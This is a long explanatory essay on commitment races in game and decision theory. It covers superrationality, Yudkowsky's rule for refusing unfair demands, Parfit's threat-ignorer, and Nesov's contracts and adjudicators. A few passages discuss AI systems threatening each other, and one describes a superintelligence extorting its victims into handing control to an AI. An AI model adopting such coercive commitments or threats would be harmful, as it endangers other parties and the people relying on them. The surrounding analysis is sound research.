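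Yudkowsky's (2016) *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament* discusses a larger version with 99 agents that follow logical decision theory and one that follows causal decision theory. If everyone plays everyone else for Hofstadter's payoffs, each cooperator gets $294 and the lone defector gets $495. The cooperators are still right to cooperate, because they would get only $99 each if they all defected.

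Yudkowsky gives two reasons why this doesn't favour causal decision theory. First, a logical agent with slightly different code, whose choices didn't match the group's, could also defect and earn $495, and it would still do better than a causal agent in Newcomb's problem. Second, the tournament is unfair because if one of the 99 defects, the other 98 defect too, while the causal agent can defect without the others defecting.

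Yudkowsky illustrates the unfairness with a $20 bill lying in the street. Two days earlier, a predictor worked out whether logical decision theory would recommend picking up the bill, and bombed an orphanage if it would. Only the logical agent's decision had any connection with the bombing, but a causal agent who picks up the bill thinks the logical agent foolishly turned down the same offer.

Yudkowsky concedes that the tournament still refutes a strong claim for logical decision theory, that its followers do at least as well in every problem that a causal agent would consider fair. The exception also seems fairly realistic. Dai later pressed the point by asking how anyone can know that they aren't in the defector's position. If they are, they should avoid becoming correlated with the cooperators, or handing their decisions to an AI system that is correlated with them.

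A group that waits in Chicken faces the same difficulty. If 99 superrational drivers wait and one driver always commits, each of the 99 gets 295 in total and the committed driver gets 495. The 99 can't do better by committing, since they would then crash into one another. But if agents could choose independently whether to join the group, committing would remain the better choice until 2/13 of them had committed, the same probability as in the original race. Superrationality stops the race only among agents whose choices are already correlated, and gives an outsider no reason to join them.

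### Should good agents reach efficient outcomes?

In the discussion under Finnveden's post, Kosoy was unsure how to handle only one class of decision problems, superrationality in games. Kosoy had proposed that agents make only commitments that expire, so that a bad early commitment can't harm them forever. Demski agreed that this usually works, "with the exception of superrationality in games as a result of commitment races". Demski didn't explain the exception, but one likely reason is that two agents can clash, or one can exploit the other, before the commitments expire.

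They also disagreed about what to expect of good agents. Kosoy thought it was more reasonable to expect a Nash equilibrium, and didn't think every group of good agents should reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, where nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. Some equilibria are Pareto-optimal when agents play repeatedly or can read each other's code, and Kosoy thought agents might be very likely to settle on one of these.

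Demski wanted an algorithm that ensures a good outcome with others that use the same algorithm, and saw no reason why this shouldn't be possible, even though no algorithm can ensure a good outcome with every possible partner. Demski knew of a strategy that does this in repeated games without random payoffs. It also learns the best response to environments with no other agents, but it converges slowly and other players can exploit it fairly easily. Demski didn't know how to extend the result to agents that learn by reasoning about similar games instead of playing them.

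Kosoy replied that it was unclear how similar two algorithms had to be to cooperate this way, or what an agent would lose in other situations by doing so. Kosoy also wasn't sure that rationality should require such cooperation, but agreed that it was worth studying.

Even Demski's standard would only partly solve the problem of commitment races. In Chicken, agents that always reached Pareto-optimal outcomes would never crash, but one could still take advantage of the other, because it is Pareto-optimal for one driver to go straight while the other swerves. Superrational drivers would avoid both problems, since each assumes that the other will make the same choice.

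Kosoy later moved towards Demski's position after considering a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player's move can depend only on what the other did in the previous round. Kosoy was fairly confident of being able to prove that, if the players care enough about the future, only mutual cooperation is what Kosoy calls a "thermodynamic" equilibrium. Kosoy also conjectured that in a much wider class of repeated games, all thermodynamic equilibria are Pareto-optimal, provided the players' strategies use limited memory. If the conjecture is true, there is some hope that suitable learning agents will reach efficient outcomes.

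The conjecture leaves out much of what makes a commitment race dangerous. Kosoy excludes one-shot games and might also have to exclude "grim triggers", strategies that change their behaviour forever after a single offence. A permanent commitment to punish is one such strategy. The result would therefore apply most naturally to agents that can resume cooperating after a conflict.

### Partners who cannot send a signal

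Oesterheld applies superrationality to agents so far apart that no signal can pass between them. He starts with a variation on Hofstadter's game in which each of twenty people can either add $2 to everyone else's payoff or take $5 for themselves. Everyone gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect.

The players don't have to be exact copies for cooperation to be worthwhile. Suppose that, from a player's own point of view, cooperating raises by d the probability that each of the other nineteen will cooperate too. The player then gains an expected $38 × d and gives up $5, so cooperating is better when d is above about 0.13. With a million other players, d would only need to be above 2.5 in a million.

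Oesterheld thinks superrationality matters little in dealings between people on Earth, because they usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. But if the universe is large enough, it probably contains many distant agents who think about such problems the way we do. Oesterheld calls any such universe or set of universes a "multiverse".

Suppose an agent cares only about reducing suffering and has already removed most of the suffering within its reach. It can create 1 more unit of value by its own standards, or 100 units by the standards of distant agents who value art and knowledge. Elsewhere, an agent that values art may be able to relieve a great deal of suffering while giving up little of what it values. If the two think alike, each can take its own generosity as evidence that the other will be generous too. The agents that the first agent helps don't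 need to return the help, or even be able to, since others that it can't help may do something for its values.

This arrangement removes some of the usual reasons to race. An agent can't show a distant agent evidence of a commitment, such as a signed bet or a discarded steering wheel. An agent that relies on general similarity also doesn't have to simulate any particular partner, so it need not learn what that partner has committed to. These are inferences from Oesterheld's setting. They don't cover agents that try to predict one another, because those agents can respond to a commitment without receiving a message about it.

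The agents would also have to decide how much weight to give each other's values. Oesterheld proposes that they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that give everyone equal gains from the compromise. Agents could still disagree about how to measure those gains, but this would probably do less harm than incompatible demands in the split-10 game. Each agent acts in its own part of the universe, so no single deal has to succeed, and a disagreement would only lead one agent to help another more or less than the other thought right.

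Finnveden warns against extending conclusions about copies to distant civilisations. These civilisations may make decisions in only partly similar ways, and only some of them may try to predict the others. They may also be in very different positions and have many more options than cooperating or defecting.

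## Refusing unfair demands instead of racing

A commitment race can happen only if at least one agent will give way when it learns that a rival has committed. Yudkowsky therefore argues that races occur only among agents that "act like idiots" when they meet a committed opponent. A more sensible agent would respond so that nobody could profit by committing against it, so its rivals would have no reason to hurry. Unlike superrational cooperation, this defence does not require the opponent to reason in the same way.

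### Making unfair demands unprofitable

Suppose two players divide 10. One demands d for itself, and the other, the responder, thinks 5 each is fair. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the responder always accepts a demand of 5 or less. It accepts a larger demand with probability slightly below 5/d and otherwise refuses, which leaves both with nothing. A demander who asks for more than 5 therefore gets slightly less than d × 5/d = 5 on average, however large the demand.

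| Demand | Chance of acceptance (just under) | Demander's average (at most) | Responder's average (about) | Average waste (about) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | always accepted | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 71% | 5 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.6 | 4.4 |

A responder that refused every demand above 5 would also make such demands unprofitable. But it would get nothing from an opponent that had committed to demanding 6, perhaps through an honest mistake, whereas the rule gets it about 3.3 on average. The acceptance probability has to be slightly below 5/d because at exactly 5/d the demander would do equally well on average by demanding 5 or 9. If the responder lowers the probability a little further below 5/d for each larger demand, the demander does best by demanding 5.

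Committing earlier gains the demander nothing, because the odds of acceptance depend only on the size of the demand. A best-responder gives in to a commitment to demand 9, but a responder that follows the rule accepts only about five times in nine, just as it would if the demander could still back down. Learning of the commitment therefore does the responder no harm, so it has no reason to avoid that information or stop thinking.

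A participant in one of the discussions with Soto described a more general version. The agent does as well as it can for itself while holding its opponent's expected payoff slightly below what the opponent would get in the outcome the agent considers fair. In Chicken, suppose the agent thinks the fair outcome is for both drivers to swerve and get 3 each. If the agent swerves with probability s, a driver committed to going straight expects 5s − 10(1 − s), which equals 3 when s is 13/15. The agent therefore swerves slightly less than 87 percent of the time. It gets about −0.47 on average, compared with 1 if it always swerved, but the other driver gains nothing by committing.

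The rule does not involve retaliation. Yudkowsky would not be locked into war with an opponent that demanded 6, or look for ways to hurt it. By contrast, the two AI systems in *The Commitment Races problem* had changed themselves to heavily punish anyone they considered a bully.

A refusal has to be final. If a refused demander could ask for 6 again, it would succeed in 35 out of 36 cases and get about 5.83 on average, so it would benefit from demanding 6. Yudkowsky's earlier version of the idea, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), makes the similar point that selling a buyer only half as much at an unfairly low price is no deterrent if the buyer can get the same offer from another seller.

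### Honest disagreement about what is fair

The 2013 post uses four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Over four rounds, each player gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. Suppose the opponent will cooperate in only three of the rounds, and only if the agent cooperates in all four. If the agent accepts, the opponent gets 14 and the agent gets 9. Both would do better than if they always defected, but Yudkowsky would refuse, because opponents would offer nothing better to a player known to accept such a bargain.

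Suppose the opponent sincerely believes that a fair outcome would give it 13 and the agent 11. Yudkowsky would accept 11 for the opponent and 10 for the agent. Each side then gets less than it would under either side's idea of fairness, so neither gains by having its own idea. Together they lose 3 of the 24 units that full cooperation would have produced, but both still do better than if they had defected throughout.

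The rule would also help Kokotajlo's two systems, which disagreed about fairness. The first system's formula gave it 6.25 of the 10 units, while the second's formula gave the first system 5. When each insisted on its own formula, they got nothing. If the first demands 6.25 and the second follows the rule, the second accepts about 80 percent of the time. On average, the first then gets about 5 units and the second about 3, so together they lose about a fifth of the total instead of all of it.

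A reader of the 2013 post proposed a less wasteful scheme, in which each side gets what the other thinks it deserves. The first system would get 5 and the second 3.75, so they would lose only 1.25 units. Another reader objected that each side would then determine only the other's payoff, so it could understate what the other deserved, out of spite or as blackmail, without losing anything itself. In Yudkowsky's version, a side that claims more than the other thinks fair lowers its own payoff.

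How much an unfair demander should lose depends on how many other agents give way. Suppose a share q of responders accept anything, and the rest accept a demand of 9 with probability a. Demanding 9 then earns 9q + 9a(1 − q) on average. If a is just below 5/9, even a few responders that always give way raise this above the 5 earned by a fair demand. To prevent this, the others would have to lower a to about 51 percent if q is 10 percent, and to about 37 percent if q is 30 percent. If more than five ninths of responders give way, demanding 9 earns more than 5 even if the others always refuse. The discussion of the 2013 post already included the point that the penalty must be steep enough to outweigh the gains from agents that accept unfair terms.

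### Who would follow the rule

Kokotajlo accepts this argument for sensible agents but fears that developers will build best-responders. A system might also learn to best-respond from its surroundings while it is still immature, because best-responding works well for an agent on its own and in many dealings with others. By the time the system could change itself, it might already be caught in a race.

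Kokotajlo later gave some reasons for optimism. An agent that understands commitment races has a reason to stop being a best-responder, and few agents will be best-responders to begin with unless somebody designs them that way. People, for example, have evolved and cultural defences against exploitation. The more common such defences are, the more likely a bully is to waste resources on fights or provoke others to unite against it.

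Wei Dai was less hopeful, because people often give in to threats and governments often negotiate with terrorists. AI systems that learned from people or deferred to them might do no better. Kokotajlo replied that most people would pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is not a major problem because governments suppress it. Dai thought exploitation by a superintelligence could be much worse than anything today. Human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and prevent rebellion, but a superintelligence could demand that its victims build and hand control to an AI that serves it.

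Dai also could not see how to turn Yudkowsky's description of what to do in one game into a decision theory, even one as informal as the original description of UDT1.1. A best-responder will take 4 over nothing, and an updateless agent will refuse only if its prior favours refusing. The version that limits the opponent's payoff covers more games, but someone still has to specify the fair outcome. *Cooperative Oracles*, a 2017 series that formalises and generalises the 2013 idea, likewise starts by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited.

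Dai had been thinking about the problem since 2009 and was not sure it had the kind of solution Yudkowsky expected. Agents might instead try to win races by being as clever as possible, or combine racing with cooperation. Yudkowsky agreed that a basic structural problem remained unresolved, and said the rule was meant to show what properties a solution should have.

Kokotajlo suspects that no simple algorithm will do well among many different agents that can learn about one another and modify themselves. One suggestion is to give an ordinary expected-utility maximiser a classifier that recognises exploitation, and forbid any action the classifier flags. An opponent that could simulate the agent might search for a kind of exploitation the classifier missed. Kokotajlo thinks the classifier could count the search itself as exploitation, if the agent knew the opponent could simulate it.

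### Opponents that do not adapt

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) calls this approach the Fair Policy. An agent following it demands a fair share and refuses unfair demands in proportion to how unfair they are. DiGiovanni argues that this fully solves the problem only if almost every agent capable of high-stakes bargaining adopts the policy, or if the opponent chooses its demand as a best response to it. The second condition is hard to justify, because an agent following the Fair Policy itself refuses to best-respond to its opponent. The opponent may also refuse to best-respond, because it expects many agents to give in to an unconditional demand.

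If some opponents adapt their demand to the responder's policy and the rest demand 9 regardless, following the rule does better than accepting everything when more than 10 percent adapt. A responder that accepts everything gets 1 from each opponent. A responder that follows the rule gets 5 from each opponent that adapts and about 0.56 on average from each of the others. A responder that always refuses unfair demands gets nothing from the others, so more than 20 percent must adapt for it to do better than accepting everything.

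So the rule can be the best choice for an agent even if most opponents will not adapt, but it does not prevent conflict with them. If r is 20 percent, a responder following the rule averages about 1.44, which is better than 1, but both sides get nothing in 44 percent of its dealings with the four fifths who will not adapt.

DiGiovanni also doubts that capable agents will all converge on the same bargaining policy, though it is reasonable to expect them to find the most effective method for many other kinds of problem. The best way to bargain depends on whom an agent meets, so agents with different histories or priors may settle on different policies. Even two agents with the same decision theory may model the situation differently or notice different evidence.

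Yudkowsky compares commitment races to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Timeless decision theory began with the suspicion that two highly intelligent agents that knew all about each other would not have to betray each other. He recommends being equally suspicious of the idea that whoever commits first must get 9. But DiGiovanni distinguishes bargaining from problems where everyone prefers the same alternative and only needs a way to reach it. Two prisoners can both aim for joint silence, but two bargainers may each insist on a different efficient outcome. Another reply to Yudkowsky was that agents in a commitment race do not know all about each other when they choose their policies.

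The 2013 post also suggests a way for agents with different standards of fairness to compromise. Each prepares a list of offers that starts with the outcome it considers fair and gets worse for both sides, for example (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), with its own payoff first. DiGiovanni explains why an agent might decline to take part. Suppose an AI called Clippy expects another, called Friendly, to back down if they don't use this procedure. If Clippy agrees to use it, Friendly no longer has to fear a very costly conflict and may therefore demand more. Friendly could promise not to demand more, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had refused.

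DiGiovanni nevertheless expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more agents will accept a fair demand than an aggressive one. Kokotajlo and DiGiovanni also agree that although nobody profits from threatening an agent that never gives in, an opponent that has already committed may hurt it anyway. DiGiovanni adds that such an opponent need not be stupid, since the commitment may have looked worthwhile at the time.

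### Punishing a standard of fairness

Soto argues that an opponent can discourage the agent's standard of fairness in the same way that Yudkowsky's rule discourages unfair demands. Suppose the opponent thinks it deserves 7. It refuses to deal with anyone whose standard is 5, but reaches agreement with anyone who accepts 7 as fair. An agent that chose its standard as a best response to this opponent would accept 7 as fair and get 3 instead of nothing. Yudkowsky's rule relies on the assumption that the opponent will adapt to the agent, while the opponent's strategy relies on the assumption that the agent will adapt to the opponent. Soto sees no general reason to trust one assumption more than the other.

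Yudkowsky denied that superintelligent agents would compete in this way. He described the contest as a game in which each player picks an ordinal, meaning a position in a sequence, as its level of sophistication. Whoever picks the higher one gets $9. He argued that sufficiently smart agents would play so that neither gained by trying to be more sophisticated than the other. If an opponent did play the ordinal game, Yudkowsky would refuse any offer below $9, and no level of sophistication the opponent picked would change this.

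Soto replied that the ordinal game was only an illustration. Superintelligent agents could conceivably adopt something close enough to Yudkowsky's proposal to reach efficient outcomes, but Soto saw no reason to think this likely. The idea that a policy should not reward sophistication is itself a higher-level standard of fairness, which agents might not share. A newly created superintelligence might believe that most others were simulating it and would best-respond, and so want to be stubborn. Soto also pointed out that an agent loses something by refusing, such as the $1 it could have accepted.

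Yudkowsky's answer to the ordinal game has a similar weakness. Refusing everything below $9 works against an opponent that will eventually yield. If two agents each wrongly expect the other to yield, both will get nothing.

In a discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto compares standards of fairness to priors, because two agents can clash if they differ in either. Soto would be much more confident that superintelligent agents would coordinate if their early beliefs could not trap them.

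### The island and the bomb

Soto also asked why a driver should ever go straight after learning that the other driver certainly will. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considers much the same question for "transparent" people, who cannot deceive one another. Suppose one person tells another, "I shall do X unless you do Y." Parfit calls this a warning if doing X would be worse only for the other person, and a threat if it would be worse for both.

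A threat-fulfiller always carries out its threats, but otherwise never does anything it believes will be worse for itself. If everyone is transparent and nobody else acts against their own interests, a threat-fulfiller can demand the largest share of any joint gain, or even enslave people. Parfit's remedy is to become a threat-ignorer, someone who never gives in to threats, even when refusing will be worse for them. A threat-fulfiller that can see this has no reason to threaten a threat-ignorer.

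By Parfit's definition, a responder that vows to refuse an offer of 4 is also making a threat, because refusing would leave both sides worse off. Parfit notes that a threat-fulfiller might make only defensive threats. But we need a standard of what each side deserves to distinguish a responder that insists on 5 from a bully that insists on 9, which again raises the question of whose standard to use.

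In Parfit's main example, two people share a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller, someone disposed to carry out threats. He has a bomb that will destroy the island unless he regularly dials a secret number, so killing him would not help. He forces the other person to work as a slave by threatening to set off the bomb. The slave then becomes a threat-ignorer, someone disposed to ignore threats. The owner of the bomb can see this change, and the slavery ends. Parfit remarks that the owner foolishly failed to threaten to ignore such a change. If he had made that threat first, becoming a threat-ignorer would have been fatal, so the result depends on who commits first.

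Later, the owner briefly forgets about the change and threatens to blow them both up unless the former slave hands over a coconut. The former slave refuses, and both die. Parfit concludes that it was rational to become a threat-ignorer, because the likely benefits greatly outweighed the risk. In his view, it was even rational for the former slave to acquire the belief that ignoring threats is always rational. But refusing to give up the coconut was irrational, because it was disastrous for the former slave and better for nobody. So a belief about what is rational can be false even when there was good reason to adopt it.

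The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed. He held that an act can be rational because it expresses a disposition that it was best to have. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and coconuts, or rational irrationality*, replied that a disposition may be worth acquiring and still be irrational to act on once it has become clearly harmful. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a LessWrong post by the philosopher Richard Chappell, uses Parfit's example against Yudkowsky's decision theory. Someone who takes both of Newcomb's boxes may wish they had the disposition that gets the opaque box filled, but they don't envy the choice to leave $1,000 behind. Ideally, they would have that disposition when the predictor makes its prediction and then unexpectedly take both boxes.

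Yudkowsky rejects the standard behind this criticism, because an updateless agent never accepted that it should do whatever is best in the situation it turns out to be in. This is partly a dispute about the word "rational", but it matters in practice for an agent that can reconsider. If the agent agrees with Parfit about the coconut, it will hand the coconut over when threatened, and a bully that can read its character will know this in advance. Parfit accordingly assumes that people could become threat-ignorers only by changing their beliefs about what is rational.

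Yudkowsky's rule makes deaths on the island rarer. Suppose the bomb's owner would lose 999 times as much by dying as it would gain from the coconut. If the agent hands over the coconut just under 99.9 percent of the time, the owner can't expect to gain from the threat. If the owner forgets this and makes the threat anyway, both die about one time in a thousand instead of every time. But Parfit's objection still fully applies on that occasion, because the agent must carry out a refusal that will kill it and can no longer deter anyone.

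To follow the rule, an agent therefore needs a commitment that still holds when refusing has become pointless. By the earlier test of changed consequences, the agent is in this respect more like a special-purpose thing than a general agent. It can make this commitment early without losing much knowledge, because it can keep learning about its opponent and use what it learns for everything except deciding whether to give in. But it also has to build in a standard of fairness. It may choose badly if it chooses early, while waiting to see what standard its opponent rewards leaves it open to the pressure Soto describes. The rule makes a bad choice less harmful, since two agents with slightly different standards will still usually reach a deal.

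## Agreeing to follow a computation nobody has run yet

An agent that follows Yudkowsky's rule must choose a standard of fairness, perhaps before it knows much about the agents it will deal with. Some years after the 2019 exchange, Nesov described a kind of commitment that leaves such questions open. Several agents agree to follow the result of a computation that none of them has run. Nesov calls the computation a contract if the agents let it influence them whatever its result.

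### Why a contract might stop the race

Nesov's everyday examples are laws, social norms and moral principles. Each shapes only one aspect of a person's behaviour, but it shapes that aspect in the same way for many people, so those people can rely on one another in that respect. An updateless agent similarly chooses one policy for all the situations it might be in. Contracts extend this to agents that want different things.

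An agent decides whether to sign a contract, and once it has signed, it no longer decides whether to obey. It can consider the contract's general features before signing, but the influence it gives the contract must not depend on the result of computing it. Nesov thinks that following contracts nobody has computed yet should prevent commitment races, and describes a race as a failure to establish a lasting contract.

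In an ordinary race, each bargainer wants to fix its own demand before it learns the other's. Under a contract, neither has a demand yet, so there is none to pre-empt. The contract can also be much simpler than the agents that sign it, so two powerful agents that could never fully predict each other may both understand it completely. Its result doesn't depend on who runs it or why, just as 23 + 17 is 40 even if someone adds it wrong. An agent's motives determine only whether it gives the contract any influence.

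### Letting a program divide the 10

Suppose Ann and Bob are about to play the split-10 game and agree that each will write the number a program assigns them. The program, which neither has run yet, will study both of them and then pick a division. Each thinks their own share is equally likely to be 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7, so each expects 5 on average.

The program gives Ann 7 and Bob 3. Bob is disappointed, but if Ann is going to write 7, he can't do better than writing 3, so keeping the agreement is in his interest even after he knows the result. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, however, a player assigned to cooperate would still gain by defecting.

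Bob might try to do better by signing with an exception that he will write 5 if the program assigns him less. If the program doesn't account for the exception, he gets nothing whenever it assigns him 3 or 4, and his average falls from 5 to 3.6. But the program analyzes both players. If it detects the exception and raises his share to 5 whenever it would have been lower, he averages 5.6 and Ann averages 4.4. An exception for anything below 7 would then get him 7 every time. If Ann added the same exception, no division would satisfy them both, and they would be back in the original game.

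Nesov requires agents to follow a contract whatever it computes, which rules out such exceptions. But a player can still be tempted to add one unless the program studies the players in a way that doesn't reward doing so.

Bob could also run the program privately and sign only if he likes the result, which amounts to the same exception. A simple contract makes this easier, because if everyone can understand the program, somebody may be able to run it early. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* raises a similar worry about minds in general, which is that even a complex mind may make its decisions using simpler algorithms, some of which a less complex rival can imagine and be influenced by.

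Nesov doesn't think learning the result early is necessarily harmful. An agent that has already fixed its policy can look at the result and follow it anyway, as with staged updating. The difficulty is convincing Ann that Bob would also have signed if the program had given him 3.

### Adjudicators

Nesov uses the term "adjudicator" for a contract that is itself an agent. A fixed formula for dividing 10 is only a contract, but a program that examines the situation on each side and works out what to do would be an adjudicator. An adjudicator doesn't need to know the agents it serves perfectly or share their values. It can start out small and later become more capable than they were when they set it up.

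Nesov has sketched how signing works. Let C be the adjudicator and P be agent A's policy for letting C's behaviour affect its own. By signing, A commits itself to making the equation

A = P(C)

true. If another agent signs with a policy Q, then B = Q(C). The same computation C now acts through both agents, so it can choose its behaviour with both in view. If P and Q are both "write the number C assigns me", C can always prevent a clash in the split-10 game. If Q contains Bob's exception, C has less influence over Bob and must decide how to respond.

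A then influences B only indirectly, through the incentives that P creates for C. This requires the copy of C that acts through B to take P into account even if it cannot observe A. Nesov's answer is that C should know something about P in advance, without observing it. This also gives each agent a reason to choose its policy strategically. If C gives way to stubborn policies, A and B can compete to have the more stubborn one.

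The two agents may not need identical adjudicators. Each could build a small delegate designed to cooperate with the other's, much as FairBot cooperates with differently written versions of itself. The agents would then have to understand only the delegates, not each other.

Some delegates serve only one side, like the managers in the quantity game. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites work showing that such delegates can make many different outcomes stable, even in a game that people play only once. They can therefore make a good outcome possible without settling which outcome the players will reach. A shared adjudicator would settle that, but the players must first agree on the adjudicator.

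### Knowledge as a contract

Nesov extends the idea to knowledge. An agent can be an abstract computation, such as an ideal updateless agent that nobody could run in practice. The world contains only limited and flawed versions of it. Nesov suggests that what these versions know about the world is a contract between the abstract agent and the world. For example, if Ann knows that Bob has no use for more than 6 units, that fact influences both his behaviour and hers. On this view, a machine-learning model similarly acquires contracts with the environment that produced its training data, and two agents in one world are coordinating with the world as a third party.

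In Nesov's 2019 argument, a general agent that tried to out-commit others lost its knowledge but kept its preference, because only the preference was part of what it was. Under the later idea, an agent could keep some of its knowledge by giving a particular piece of it lasting influence over one part of its behaviour. The agent would then be committed to using that piece of knowledge, as a predictor is committed to its method of predicting, but could remain a general agent in everything else.

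It can also be enough for one small part of the agent to be ignorant of a fact while the rest knows it. Nesov thinks that work on logical updatelessness goes wrong by treating the fact as unknown to the whole agent at some stage. Nesov imagines an agent O that knows the 100th digit of pi is odd. O negotiates with U, which doesn't know whether the digit is odd or even, and with a hypothetical agent E, which "knows" that it is even. Since the digit is odd, O has no reason of its own to care about E. But O cares about U, and U has to take E seriously.

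If O faces counterfactual mugging on this digit and odd is the losing result, U still assigns a value of $4,950 to an agreement to pay, as it would if the mugging used a coin. O can pay under that agreement and still use the digit for every other purpose.

Nesov also says that values are a kind of knowledge, and that a small part of an agent needn't know all of the agent's values. This weakens the 2019 contrast between preference and knowledge, because a small enough contract may contain very little of either.

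A contract with a rival differs from one with the world because a rival may choose its behaviour to exploit an agent that relies on it, whereas the digits of pi don't change in response to who relies on them. If Ann lets her knowledge that Bob has committed to 9 determine what she writes, she gives in like any other best-responder. Even if she calls that knowledge a contract, she still has to settle which of her decisions it should influence, and she may have to do so early.

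### An Omega that nobody can reach

In *canaletto's shortform*, the LessWrong user canaletto questions whether agents that can never interact could trade. Suppose each of two such agents can make either 1 unit of what the other wants or half a unit of what it wants itself. If they help each other, each gets 1 unit instead of 0.5. An agent that helps itself while the other helps it gets 1.5. Since an agent that helps gives up 0.5 units, it should help only if doing so raises the probability that the other helps by more than 50 percentage points. An agent would find this very hard to establish about a distant agent, especially one with a reason to seem more cooperative than it is.

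Nesov proposed contracts as an answer, and canaletto asked how they would apply to a case set in the distant future, when civilisation is splitting into regions that can no longer affect one another. You learn that a region that split off before you were born contains an Omega. It will give $1 million to charity if you burn $1,000, but only $1,000 if you don't. The question is whether you should burn the money, given that you care about charity.

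Nesov's answer is yes. The contract is the fact that this Omega exists and that you know about it. From this fact you can conclude that burning the money is right, and Omega can conclude that it should donate the million. You have to commit to acting on your conclusion before you know what it is. If you concluded that you should keep the money, you would keep it and Omega would not donate the million.

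Burning the money brings charity an extra $999,000. Suppose you value a dollar for charity as much as a dollar of your own, and you think there is no chance of an Omega with the opposite rule. Then you should burn the money if you think there is more than about a 0.1 percent chance that Omega exists and works as described. The contract doesn't include these probabilities. As canaletto pointed out when posing the case, you would need good grounds for believing that Omega works that way, perhaps its reputation.

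Nesov accepted that contracts don't add much here, but expected them to be more useful when the contract itself has to examine a situation and decide what to do. The case still illustrates that two parties can coordinate through one simple fact without simulating each other in detail.

But somebody still has to show that the other party obeys the contract. A large, inscrutable agent might create a small one that others can understand and promise to follow it, but canaletto thought this promise would be as hard to judge as the large agent itself. Nesov replied that the large agent can't change the result of the small agent's computation. That is true, but the large agent can ignore the result. Agents in separate regions also can't inspect each other's proposed contracts and delegates, as people who deal with each other repeatedly can.

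Nesov also replied that your part is to follow the contract, while the contract itself accounts for who else will follow it. This doesn't require information about any particular agent, as long as there is enough information about the whole class of agents that might follow the contract. An assurance contract, which binds people only if enough others join, may require only the number who join.

This shifts the problem to estimating how many agents will obey. In the trade above, suppose a contract calls for everyone to help, and a share s of possible partners obey. Those who obey get s on average, compared with 0.5 if nobody helps anyone else, so the contract should call for helping only if s is above one half. An agent that disobeys gets more, 0.5 + s. Agents that rely on the contract therefore need some reason to trust its estimate of s.

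Earlier in the discussion, canaletto suggested a partial solution that relies on some large agents having once been small. Another agent can see what a small agent has committed to and do its own part. Once the small agent has grown, it can check that the other agent did so, and then do what it promised. But it must commit very early, when it is most likely to choose badly, so canaletto thinks it should make fewer choices at that stage.

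### Postponing the facts

In the discussion of *The Commitment Races problem*, Jesse Clifton, who has studied conflict between AI systems at the Center on Long-Term Risk, suggested a simpler commitment. Before working out the facts, an agent promises that when it meets a bargaining partner, the two will use a set procedure to agree on a model of the world and then apply a bargaining solution to it.

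Even agents that use the same formula can clash if they disagree about the facts. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing 10 units and both use the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Ann can use all 10. She believes that Bob can use only 6, so she demands 6.25. Bob believes he can use 8, so he demands 4.44. The demands add up to 10.69, so both get nothing. An agreed model would prevent this clash, but not the one in Kokotajlo's example, where the two sides had committed to different formulas. To prevent that clash, the two sides would also have to leave the formula undecided and agree on how to choose it, which would make Clifton's suggestion similar to one of Nesov's contracts.

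Kokotajlo found the commitment reasonable but had questions about the details. Some partners might be cooperative but unwilling to agree on a model of the world. Kokotajlo had also seen other commitments that seemed good turn out to be dangerous, and wanted a stronger reason to think this one was safe.

Clifton proposed an exception. The agent would use the procedure unless its partner gave reasons that convinced a trusted "deliberation module", a part of the agent that produces and examines arguments. Kokotajlo liked the idea, provided the module would neither give in to bullying nor engage in it. He thought it should reason about universal principles and obvious points of agreement, because a module that looked for the best expected outcome would give in to threats like any best-responder.

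Rivals can exploit an exception of this kind by searching for a bad argument that the module will accept. A module that rejected every unfamiliar argument would be safer, but it would be useless in the unforeseen cases the exception was meant for. Clifton agreed that someone should try to formalise such commitments and find out what they guarantee.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, describes a related weakness in agents that keep every commitment their earlier selves would have made. An attacker needs to find only one earlier self that would have made a foolish commitment. If there are 100 earlier selves and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being one that would, the attacker succeeds about 63 percent of the time. Ngo suggests setting a higher standard for commitments that reach further into the future. Nesov replied that an agent using updateless decision theory has only one idealised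 past self, which chooses the whole policy at once. But an agent that follows many separate contracts may have the weakness Ngo described, and its main protection is that each contract controls only a narrow part of its behaviour.

### Following the same adviser

Ngo has also proposed symmetric commitments, in which each agent promises to follow some person's advice if the other does too. Such commitments suit long and complicated dealings that offer many chances to take a small advantage. The agents can't list all these chances beforehand, but a wise and neutral adviser would advise against taking each one as it came up. They don't have to consult the adviser if they can work out what the advice would be. Agents that can't communicate need an adviser whom both would think of, such as the central figure of a shared religion.

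Ngo regards updateless choice as a special case in which each agent keeps forgetting information until it no longer knows which of the two it is. Suppose Ann and Bob do this in the example where Bob really can use only 6 units. Each now thinks it is equally likely to be Ann or Bob. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both divide all 10 units, so each agent expects 5 under either. Neither has a reason to favour one formula over the other, but they still need an obvious choice or a shared adviser to settle which to use.

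In Ngo's view, updateless decision theory is prone to commitment races because it treats each agent as committing separately, and symmetric commitments avoid this. A reader objected that this assumes the problem is already solved, because agents can race over whether to make only symmetric commitments. For example, Bob could commit to demanding 7 and refuse to follow any adviser. If Ann is a best-responder, she will then write 3.

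The reader thought Nesov's contracts had a similar limitation. They might help agents that are already fairly nice start cooperating, but would not prevent coordination failures in general. Nesov denied that the idea was about niceness. Contracts describe what coordination might look like once agents have established it, and a theory of coordination would still have to explain how they should establish it.

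### Racing over which contract to follow

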